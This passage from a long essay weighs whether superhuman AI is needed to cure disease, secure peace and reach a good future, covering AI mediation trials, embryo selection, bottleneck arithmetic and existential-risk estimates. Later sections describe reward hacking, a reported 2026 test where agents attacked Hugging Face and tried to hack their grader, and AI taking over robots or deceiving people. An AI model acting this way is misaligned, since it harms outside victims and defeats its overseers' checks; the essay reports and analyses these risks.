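In 75 groups, an extra participant also wrote statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred them. The groups chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. These participants had some instruction but weren't professional mediators.

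In other groups, opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, the equivalent of four people in every hundred changing sides. It didn't rise among people who only read one another's opinions. When 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the system, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

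Much of the effect may come from the procedure rather than the machine. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly when a group preferred the human mediator's statement. Tessler and colleagues say the system's main promise lies in making deliberation fast, fair and possible on a large scale, more than in any "superhuman" skill. Their language model was small and already dated in 2024, so this kind of help doesn't depend on superintelligence.

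A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three people five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake overall. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement compared with having no facilitator. Participants still preferred having one and said they felt more included, although their shares of the conversation were no more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. These facilitators were ordinary chatbots with written instructions, whereas Tessler's system was specially trained and people had longer to think, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

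Bargaining is closer to what governments do when they try to avoid a war. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a dispute over a basketball shirt between a human seller and an AI buyer. The buyer mainly wanted a refund, and many sellers badly wanted the buyer to remove a negative review, so both could gain from a swap. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than untrained human mediators did, and they suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that the AI mediators led to better deals. They could also see how much each side valued each issue. Real negotiators often hide this information, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile deals fail as a result.

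People who let an AI bargain for them may also do badly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. Newer models may bargain harder, but if both sides do so, they may reach fewer agreements.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of similar methods in 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023. More than 100 people took part. One of the two scoring methods ranked each proposed statement by its support in whichever group liked it least, so a statement popular with only one side scored badly. A language model combined the best statements, experts reviewed the results, and the participants voted. At least 84% of participants on each side supported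 the final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders. However, all the participants already worked for peace, and they couldn't order anyone to stop fighting.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast an AI mediator is, participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the more people delegate, the less they understand or control what their representatives agree to.

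### Institutions that people have tested

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents to hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Over 1,000 such processes have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) studied a similar event in which 523 American voters met for a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. The event gave voters time, balanced information and conversations with people who disagreed with them, but it didn't make them more intelligent.

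Governments don't have to do what assemblies recommend. Ireland held a referendum on abortion after an assembly proposed changing the law, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. But Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more democracy, says that Ireland's new drugs strategy only partly follows another assembly's recommendations. Assemblies may also have a benefit that AI representatives would lack. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that assemblies build abilities that citizens keep only through practice.

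Other reforms have measured results too:

- **Forecasting.** Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers in an American intelligence tournament less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. It made their forecasts of world events 6% to 11% more accurate. Most of the questions were about the following year or less, so this doesn't show that people can foresee dangers decades away.
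- **Audits.** The economist Benjamin Olken (2007) studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Telling villages that government auditors would definitely check their project, instead of having about a 4% chance of an audit, cut missing spending by around eight percentage points.
- **Promises to buy.** In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to help pay for pneumococcal vaccines, which prevent a common cause of pneumonia, if companies would supply poor countries cheaply. Michael Kremer and colleagues (2020) report that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, though some of this would probably have happened anyway.

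All of these reforms count as human-level because ordinary people designed and ran them. They also fit Hanson's advice to try solutions on a small scale first. But they don't show that similar reforms would work between governments that distrust each other, since no auditor can enter another country's missile base without permission.

Weyl, Evans and White propose a much larger programme in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Noema. They call for "reverse alignment", which means preparing institutions for AI as well as preparing AI for people. Their "grand challenges" include proving online that someone is a real person without revealing their identity, helping courts cope with a flood of AI-written claims, and retraining workers before their jobs change. They say history suggests "the binding constraint is rarely the absence of good ideas",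 and blame the lack of arrangements that let different groups work together and of patient funding. Alexander also thinks people aren't short of ideas.

The evidence from Weyl and colleagues is mixed. They say that Community Notes roughly halve the resharing of posts that carry them. But Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no sign that introducing the system reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes usually appeared too late. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that most "smart city" projects struggled, and that India's digital identity system gave many people access to banking but wrongly denied food rations to some of the poorest. Several of their successful precedents also took decades. Another, the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement on the world economy, followed a depression and two world wars, but some disasters could leave people unable to make such reforms.

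### Raising human intelligence

Some ways to make people more intelligent are old and cheap. Iodine deficiency in the womb damages the brain, and James Feyrer and colleagues (2017) estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of Americans. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) found that each extra year of school adds between one and five IQ points. These measures bring more people closer to their potential, but they don't make anyone more intelligent than the most intelligent people alive today.

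Parents might go further by choosing among embryos created through IVF. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could add. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, calculates a score that predicts intelligence, and implants the embryo with the highest score. On average, this raises the child's IQ above that of the parents' other embryos by about

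k × 15 × √(v/2),

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and v is the share of that variation that the genetic score can predict. Dividing v by 2 reflects the fact that siblings vary less than unrelated people. The value of k depends on the number of embryos and grows slowly, from 1.16 for five to 1.54 for ten.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score predicts 50% of the variation | Gain if it predicts 5% |
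|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.9 |

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates match the middle column, which assumes far more accurate genetic scores than existed in 2014. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the scores available at the time and expected a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Individual results would also vary widely. In most of the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height wasn't the tallest.

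Scores have improved since then, and companies have begun to sell them. According to a 2024 Guardian investigation, the American company Heliospect told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points, and charged up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. The six-point figure is the company's own claim, and few couples could get close to 100 usable embryos. Even a gain of ten points would leave most of these children well within the range of people alive today. A child selected in 2027 would be unlikely to start a research career before about 2050.

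Shulman and Bostrom describe a more powerful method, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. They estimate that ten rounds would raise IQ by at most about 130 points. Nobody can yet do this with human cells, and the genetic scores might stop predicting intelligence so far beyond the range of the people whose DNA was used to develop them. If the method worked, it might produce superhuman intelligence in biological form, so it would support the claim that a good future needs more than human intelligence.

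Critics of embryo selection worry that rich parents would buy advantages for their children, and that others would feel pressure to follow. Disability campaigners object to treating some lives as less worth starting. The genetic scores used to compare embryos work best for people of European ancestry, and those that predict more schooling also predict a slightly higher risk of bipolar disorder. Some of these objections also apply to private schools, and a government could reduce the inequality by paying for everyone. But a mistake in a genetic score could affect many children before anyone noticed.

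Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence, and they see making people more intelligent as one of the more promising ways forward. They think alignment, the problem of building superintelligence safely, is too hard for today's researchers, and they hope more intelligent people could solve it. But people don't need to solve alignment if they can get what they want without building superintelligence.

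### Making people kinder

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that raising intelligence alone could make things worse, because cleverer people would invent more dangerous weapons and it is much easier to kill a million people than to save them. Human moral feelings developed in small groups, so people care strongly about those near them and weakly about strangers and future generations. The two philosophers therefore want both moral education and research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. These proposals address Hassabis's complaint that people are selfish and short-sighted.

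No such treatment has worked reliably. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) had people decide how much money to entrust to a stranger. Among those who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% of those given a placebo. But Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 677 people and found no overall effect. Other experiments suggest that oxytocin can make people favour their own group, which would not help prevent wars.

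The bioethicist John Harris objects that people who couldn't choose to do wrong would lose an important freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who is strongly inclined to be kind is still free, just as naturally kind people are. They acknowledge a more practical difficulty, that the people who develop and distribute the treatment they propose would be the same flawed people who need it. The cruellest people might refuse a voluntary treatment, while a compulsory one would give governments the power to change what their citizens care about. A country that made only its own people more trusting might also become easier to exploit.

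### Whether these routes replace superintelligence or delay it

The claim that we need superhuman intelligence to address the evils almost everyone condemns already looks weak. Pneumococcal vaccines saved hundreds of thousands of lives through ordinary science and a well-designed promise to pay for them. Better tools could speed up such work, and many would be far from superintelligent.

There is much less evidence that these alternatives could bring lasting peace and secure survival. None of the experiments in mediation or voting included anyone who could start a nuclear war. Rival governments would have to adopt these methods and keep them working for generations, and nobody knows how long that would take. Limits on the most dangerous AI might provide some of that time, but, as Aguirre says, they will get harder to maintain. For peace and survival, the alternatives may only postpone the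 need for something more intelligent than humans.

Aguirre thinks waiting is still the better choice, because people could build superintelligence later if they learned how to do it safely, and almost everyone would benefit then. Someone who dies of an incurable disease in the meantime wouldn't, so it matters how much faster a superintelligence could find a cure than researchers with good tools.

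## What greater intelligence would add, and what would still limit it

According to premise 5 of the track-record argument, superhuman intelligence would supply what people lack. This is true only if intelligence is what they lack, or if it can make up for what they lack. A superintelligence would probably find some cures sooner than people with good tools would. How much sooner depends on how much of the work is thinking.

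### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has no spare planes. Economists call the gain from adding a little more of something its marginal return. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applies this idea to intelligence and asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but Amodei thinks it would still face five limits.

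| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | New laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories about particles and too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Inherent complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
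| Human constraints | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power | Better-run clinical trials |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, which severely limits how far ahead anyone can predict them. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days.

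Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first and less over time, as it finds ways around some of them. A former biologist, he thinks intelligence is especially useful in biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

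His evidence is that a few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

CRISPR is a good example of something that people overlooked and a better mind might have noticed. But Amodei also mentions promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines, that other scientists failed to support for years. Better funding might have fixed that. He says discoveries would come faster if there were many more talented, creative researchers, so his claim is partly about the number of researchers. If each advance takes more researchers than the last, a large population of AI systems about as able as good human scientists might provide much of the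 gain. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he admits that people may take such predictions for propaganda.

### How much a bottleneck costs

Suppose a project takes ten years, and AI can speed up 60% of the work but can't speed up the other 40%. If AI does its part s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about computers with many processors in 1967.

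| Speed of the part AI can help with | Speed of the whole project | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 7 years |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 4.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.46 | 4.06 years |
| No limit | 2.5 | 4 years |

AI can make the whole project at most 2.5 times as fast, however intelligent it is. A tenfold speed-up of the 60% that AI can accelerate saves 5.4 years, and an unlimited speed-up saves only about seven months more. If good tools can provide the tenfold speed-up, superintelligence adds little to a project like this one, unless it can also shorten the remaining 40%.

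### Developing a medicine

For medicines, the slow part may be more than 40%. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), says a new drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. If researchers took five years to find the candidate, the whole project would take about twelve and a half years. An AI system that found it in an afternoon would cut that to about seven and a half, making the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

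That calculation is about one medicine, and AI could work on thousands at once. It could also choose better candidates to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If half succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of candidates would produce five times as many medicines, even if no trial ran any faster.

Better drugs might shorten the trials too. Amodei says many trials are slow because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The number of participants a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many people. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But those vaccines had enormous funding, and the disease was spreading so fast that it soon became clear whether they worked. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent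 Alzheimer's disease have to wait to see which participants develop it.

A powerful drug can also have rare side effects. However well the drug works, researchers need to give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. An AI system that could predict such harms from a person's biology would reduce the need for large trials, but regulators would first want evidence that its predictions were accurate.

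If regulators don't change their methods, more candidates could mean longer waits. Suppose they can assess 100 candidates a year and receive 100. If AI raises the number they receive to 1,000 a year, then 900 will be waiting after the first year, and the last of them will wait nine years. Amodei warns that AI will "jam or overload" the present system, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer simulations in place of some tests. People could make that reform without superintelligence, and they would need the reform to get the full benefit of superintelligence.

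### How Amodei's view has changed

In 2024 Amodei mainly described the benefits AI could bring and how soon they might arrive. His 2026 essays give much more space to AI moving too fast for people to control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he said AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so helping to build its own successors. By September he thought progress had become "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he asked companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole job of improving themselves.

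These views are fairly compatible. Much AI research consists of writing and testing software, so fewer of the five limits apply to it than to medicine, although it still needs chips, electricity and time to train each model. AI systems could therefore become more intelligent much faster than hospitals could test the systems' inventions. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI might go from an amusing toy to his country of geniuses. In 2024 he treated human constraints mostly as an obstacle to progress. He still wants to loosen the ones on new medicines, but he now wants to add some to AI.

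### Why sceptics expect less

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He says nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the published research, because scientists haven't yet done the necessary experiments. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. He also doesn't think simulations can replace experiments. A model runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

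That may be true of a complete simulation, but a useful one can leave out most of the detail. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following every atom as the protein folds. But it learned to do this from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so it also supports Kelly's point about data. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He mainly objects to the idea that it would bring instant progress, which Amodei rejects too.

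Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, is more doubtful about the value of intelligence. His essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, in the online magazine Persuasion, describes an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want the street dug up. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He thinks a superintelligence might understand these problems but would have no way to overcome them.

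People have sometimes overcome these obstacles. When Ek Sonn Chan took over the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, in 1993, it was losing about 72% of its water to leaks and theft. He got rid of corrupt staff, installed meters and made powerful customers pay their bills. Foreign lenders helped pay for new pipes. Within about fifteen years, losses had fallen to around 6%. Some of this took courage and authority, which a clever plan can't replace. But a good plan clearly helped, so Fukuyama seems too pessimistic about what intelligence can do. The example is even stronger evidence against the claim that cities need superintelligence to get clean water.

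*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products. He says there is a big gap between what a model can do and a product that people find useful.

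Electricity shows how long the later stages can take. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s but didn't gain most of the benefit until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. A better motor wouldn't have sped this up much, because owners still had to learn how to use it, and many waited until their old equipment wore out.

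### Ways round a bottleneck

Unlike an electric motor, however, a superintelligence could redesign a factory. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" apply to its progress. An AI system that could do a skilled employee's whole job might need less reorganisation than a new kind of machine does, and it could plan its own introduction. If old companies were slow to adopt it, new ones could use it from the start and take their customers.

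A similar reply applies to experiments. A superintelligence that couldn't make cells divide faster might design a test that needed fewer cell divisions, learn more from each experiment, or run ten thousand at once. A sceptic who wants to be sure that a limit will hold has to rule out every way round it, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Showing that superintelligence is required is about as hard, because it means ruling out every institution that people might invent.

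Some limits are much more likely to hold than others. Nobody expects greater intelligence to change the speed of light, and better reasoning wouldn't remove the reasons rivals have to break their promises. The need for human consent is a different kind of limit, because an AI system could often overcome it by offering people a better deal, such as compensation for the shopkeepers whose street is full of holes. The system might also deceive or force people. Amodei says that an aligned AI system wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, so it would have to accept some delays that a less scrupulous one could avoid.

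Robots raise the same problem. A superintelligence would carry out experiments faster with its own robots than by depending on people, but people could at least refuse to do the work. Amodei expects that powerful AI could take control of existing robots or build new ones, and he gives this as a reason to worry that it could take over the world.

### What has happened in software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI already writes a lot of code and programmers keep a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Some used autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. Others also used agents that write code alongside them, and some used agents that complete a task alone. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool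 with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

| What developers produced | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason is that people still have to review the code and manage its release. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple formula gives a sense of what that means. Suppose output depends on the amount of AI work, A, and human work, H, in this way:

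(0.6 × A⁻³ + 0.4 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If A then grows without limit while H stays the same, output rises by only about 36%. Replacing each 3 with a 1 gives Amdahl's law, with an elasticity of 0.5 and output limited to 2.5 times its starting level. The economists' own model links several stages of work, so the 36% is only an illustration.

In data from four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores, new apps have become more common since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't increased. A larger share of new apps found hardly any users. The data can't show whether the apps are poor or people need more time to discover the good ones.

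This is fairly good evidence about recent tools but weak evidence about superintelligence. People check AI-written code partly because it contains mistakes, and a system that made far fewer mistakes would need less checking. The increase in releases has also grown with the tools, from about 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three kinds together. Results in this field go out of date quickly. A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) found that the AI tools available early that year slowed experienced developers by 19%. The GitHub figures also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

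Two of the bottlenecks could remain even if the tools stopped making mistakes. People have limited time to use new apps, however good the apps are. They also review code to check that it does what they want and nothing else, which becomes harder as the code's author becomes more intelligent than the reviewer. They could stop checking, but then they would have to trust the system's aims.

### Intelligence and aims

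Greater intelligence makes a system better at reaching a goal, but somebody still has to choose the goal. *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (Socher, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells an AI system to raise customer satisfaction scores at its call centre. The system could have a million bots make short calls and leave top ratings. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system gets the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

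Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, worked with colleagues on a simulated economy in which they told an AI planner to find the tax rules that maximised equality multiplied by productivity. A society with an equality of 0.9 and a productivity of 100 would score 90, and so would one with an equality of 0.6 and a productivity of 150, though many people would strongly prefer one of them. Socher points out that the planner could also have scored highly while destroying the environment or making everybody miserable.

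A more intelligent system would probably be better at working out what its designers meant. It could also settle many disputes about facts, such as how much a tax would reduce investment. But when people disagree about how much growth to give up for equality, there may be no shared intention for it to work out. This matters much less for curing tuberculosis, which nearly everyone would define the same way, than for "solving" inequality, which could mean equal incomes, equal opportunities or something else.

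Even if people agreed on a goal, a superintelligence might not share it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The usual argument is that an agent can use reasoning to work out how to get what it wants and what will happen if it does, but reasoning alone can't change what it ultimately wants. A chess program, for example, can get much better at chess without gaining any goal besides winning.

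Some philosophers think that a sufficiently rational mind would recognise moral truths and be motivated by them. If so, a superintelligence might correct its makers' bad aims. Human history offers little support for this. A psychologist who tested the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg found that their average IQ was about 128. But their intelligence was within the human range, so their example doesn't show how a far greater mind would behave.

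The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Amodei says AI models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text, so their aims aren't drawn at random from everything a mind could want. He considers dangerous aims a real risk, though he doesn't think they are inevitable or that anyone can show from first principles that they are even probable.

An incident in July 2026 made that risk easier to imagine. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. This is similar to sending bots to rate the call centre, except that the victims were outside the company. Amodei says his own company, Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, has had similar but less severe incidents. He thinks a more capable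 swarm with equally bad aims could have caused catastrophic damage.

When people disagree about goals, a superintelligence might try to persuade everyone to accept the same answer. That would help greatly if its arguments were good and people could check them. But if it could persuade people of almost anything, their agreement would be poor evidence that the answer was right.

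## Survival, the best futures and the decision when to build

The claim that people need superhuman intelligence is most plausible for secure survival and a near-best future, two of the three grades of good future. A badly built superintelligence would also put both at risk.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one mainly by luck. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which hardly anyone except governments can make, but nobody knew this before physicists did the research. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities probably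 wouldn't have lasted long.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so it could fall far short of extinction.

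Bostrom considers what safety would take if the hypothesis is true, without claiming that it is. The world would need global governance strong enough to bind every state and policing good enough to stop almost any individual. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and human officers review anything suspicious. He says this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year.

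Unlike someone drawing from an urn, people have some choice about what to invent first, and some inventions protect against others. A government could pay for better vaccines and air filters before it let laboratories publish ways to make a virus deadlier. But other governments would have to do the same, so this approach still depends on countries cooperating.

### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He counts extinction, permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny as existential catastrophes. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%.

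| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| One in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| One in 100 | 90% | 37% |
| One in 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| One in 6, then halving every century | 70% | 70% |

The last row shows why Ord's idea of existential security requires risk to stay low and keep falling. A constant risk, however small, makes an existential catastrophe almost certain in the long run. Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay at one in six, because he thinks humanity will either get it under control or fail to survive.

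His estimate also includes a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. If the risks are independent, the others come to about 7% a century, and at that rate humanity would have a 46% chance of surviving ten centuries. If a superintelligence had a 10% chance of destroying humanity and would otherwise remove every other danger, building it would raise the chance of survival to 90%. This is a serious argument for building it, but it assumes that people would otherwise make no progress in reducing the other risks for a thousand years. If they could halve those risks every century without a superintelligence, their chance of survival would be 86%.

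### Whether governance would be enough

Most of the measures Bostrom describes need power and agreement more than exceptional intelligence. An ordinary police officer can recognise someone making a bomb in a kitchen. Inspectors already visit nuclear plants, and a treaty could allow similar inspections of laboratories that make DNA. If the world's governments agreed to do these things, they could probably reduce some of the greatest dangers without superhuman intelligence.

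It is less clear that human institutions could keep preventing disasters indefinitely. Few institutions have lasted a thousand years, and none has had to prevent every disaster for that long. A superintelligence with stable aims might do better than a long series of human governments. It might also foresee a civilisation-destroying technology that no human scientist would recognise as dangerous. Nobody can show that better governance would always be enough, because such technologies may be possible.

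But this century governments only need to reduce the risk enough that their successors can reduce it further, not solve the problem for all time. Trying too hard for permanent safety could also create a singleton that nobody could remove.

### A narrow target

If humanity survives, it may still miss most of what it could have achieved. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) distinguish "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does survive in this sense. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best, so the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it only to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

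These numbers are invented, so the argument depends on whether a good future is easy to reach. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, compares reaching a good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and visible, if the navigation works, or if only one of several boats has to get there.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very few of the possible futures may be among the best. They point out that a society could seem wonderful to its members while committing a moral catastrophe, as many past societies did with slavery. A rich and peaceful world might treat animals or digital minds terribly. It might also give everyone a pleasant life when far better ones were possible.

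One reason small errors might be so costly is that the value of a future could be a product of many factors instead of a sum. If a society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten independent factors, their average is 0.8, but their product is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

It would lose nearly nine tenths of the possible value without doing badly on any factor. The result also depends on whether the factors are independent. Suppose a society has a 0.8 probability of getting each factor completely right, and scores 0 on any factor it gets wrong. The expected value is again 0.11 if the factors are independent, but 0.8 if a society wise enough to get one right always gets the others right.

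Many people will doubt that value works like this. A future with superb art and slightly unfair taxes doesn't seem to lose a fifth of its value because of the taxes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as nearly ideal. On one such view, value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, so a society that never leaves Earth may lose almost all the value it could have had. On a less fussy view, a free and prosperous Earth might already be close to the best possible future.

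*No Easy Eutopia* limits each factor to a value above zero and no greater than one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essay series that includes it, calls this a major mistake because people could easily produce a future worse than nothing. It also notes that the model becomes extreme as factors are added. With 200 factors at 0.8 each, a future would have about 4 × 10^−20 of the best possible value, and improving it might matter more than survival even if improvement were almost impossible.

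Such tiny fractions can also mislead. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes the reply that a world with a minute share of the greatest possible value needn't be barren. Today's world without any of its pain or injustice might be such a world. Most people would be delighted with it, so the near-best grade may be a higher standard than they want.

### Whether people could find it by thinking longer

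Ord recommends that once humanity is safe, people think carefully about what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. He calls this the Long Reflection and would accept a delay of centuries. Philosophers' failure to agree about ethics after at least 2,500 years of argument is poor evidence about what billions of educated people could work out in another thousand. For most of those 2,500 years, few people could read, let alone work on ethics full-time.

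*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that reflection probably wouldn't lead everyone to the same moral views. If there is a moral truth, it may be too strange to motivate the people who discover it. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. Suppose a tenth of people care mainly about filling distant galaxies with good lives, and the rest care mainly about life near Earth. The minority could give up its claims near Earth in return for the galaxies, and both groups would get most of what they wanted. Such a trade needs enforceable agreements but no superhuman insight. It could go wrong if some people gained power by threatening to create things that others hated, such as suffering.

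A superintelligence could help people reflect by finding bad assumptions and missed arguments. It might be required if the best future depends on more considerations than any human could hold in mind. But people who couldn't follow its reasoning would have to trust its judgement about which future to aim for, and they might reach the wrong one faster. According to a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends aiming first for "viatopia", a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. People could at least start working towards viatopia without superhuman intelligence, provided they survive and avoid permanent decisions.

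### Bostrom's case for building soon

People who think superintelligence is required still have to decide when to build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. Going without superintelligence is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

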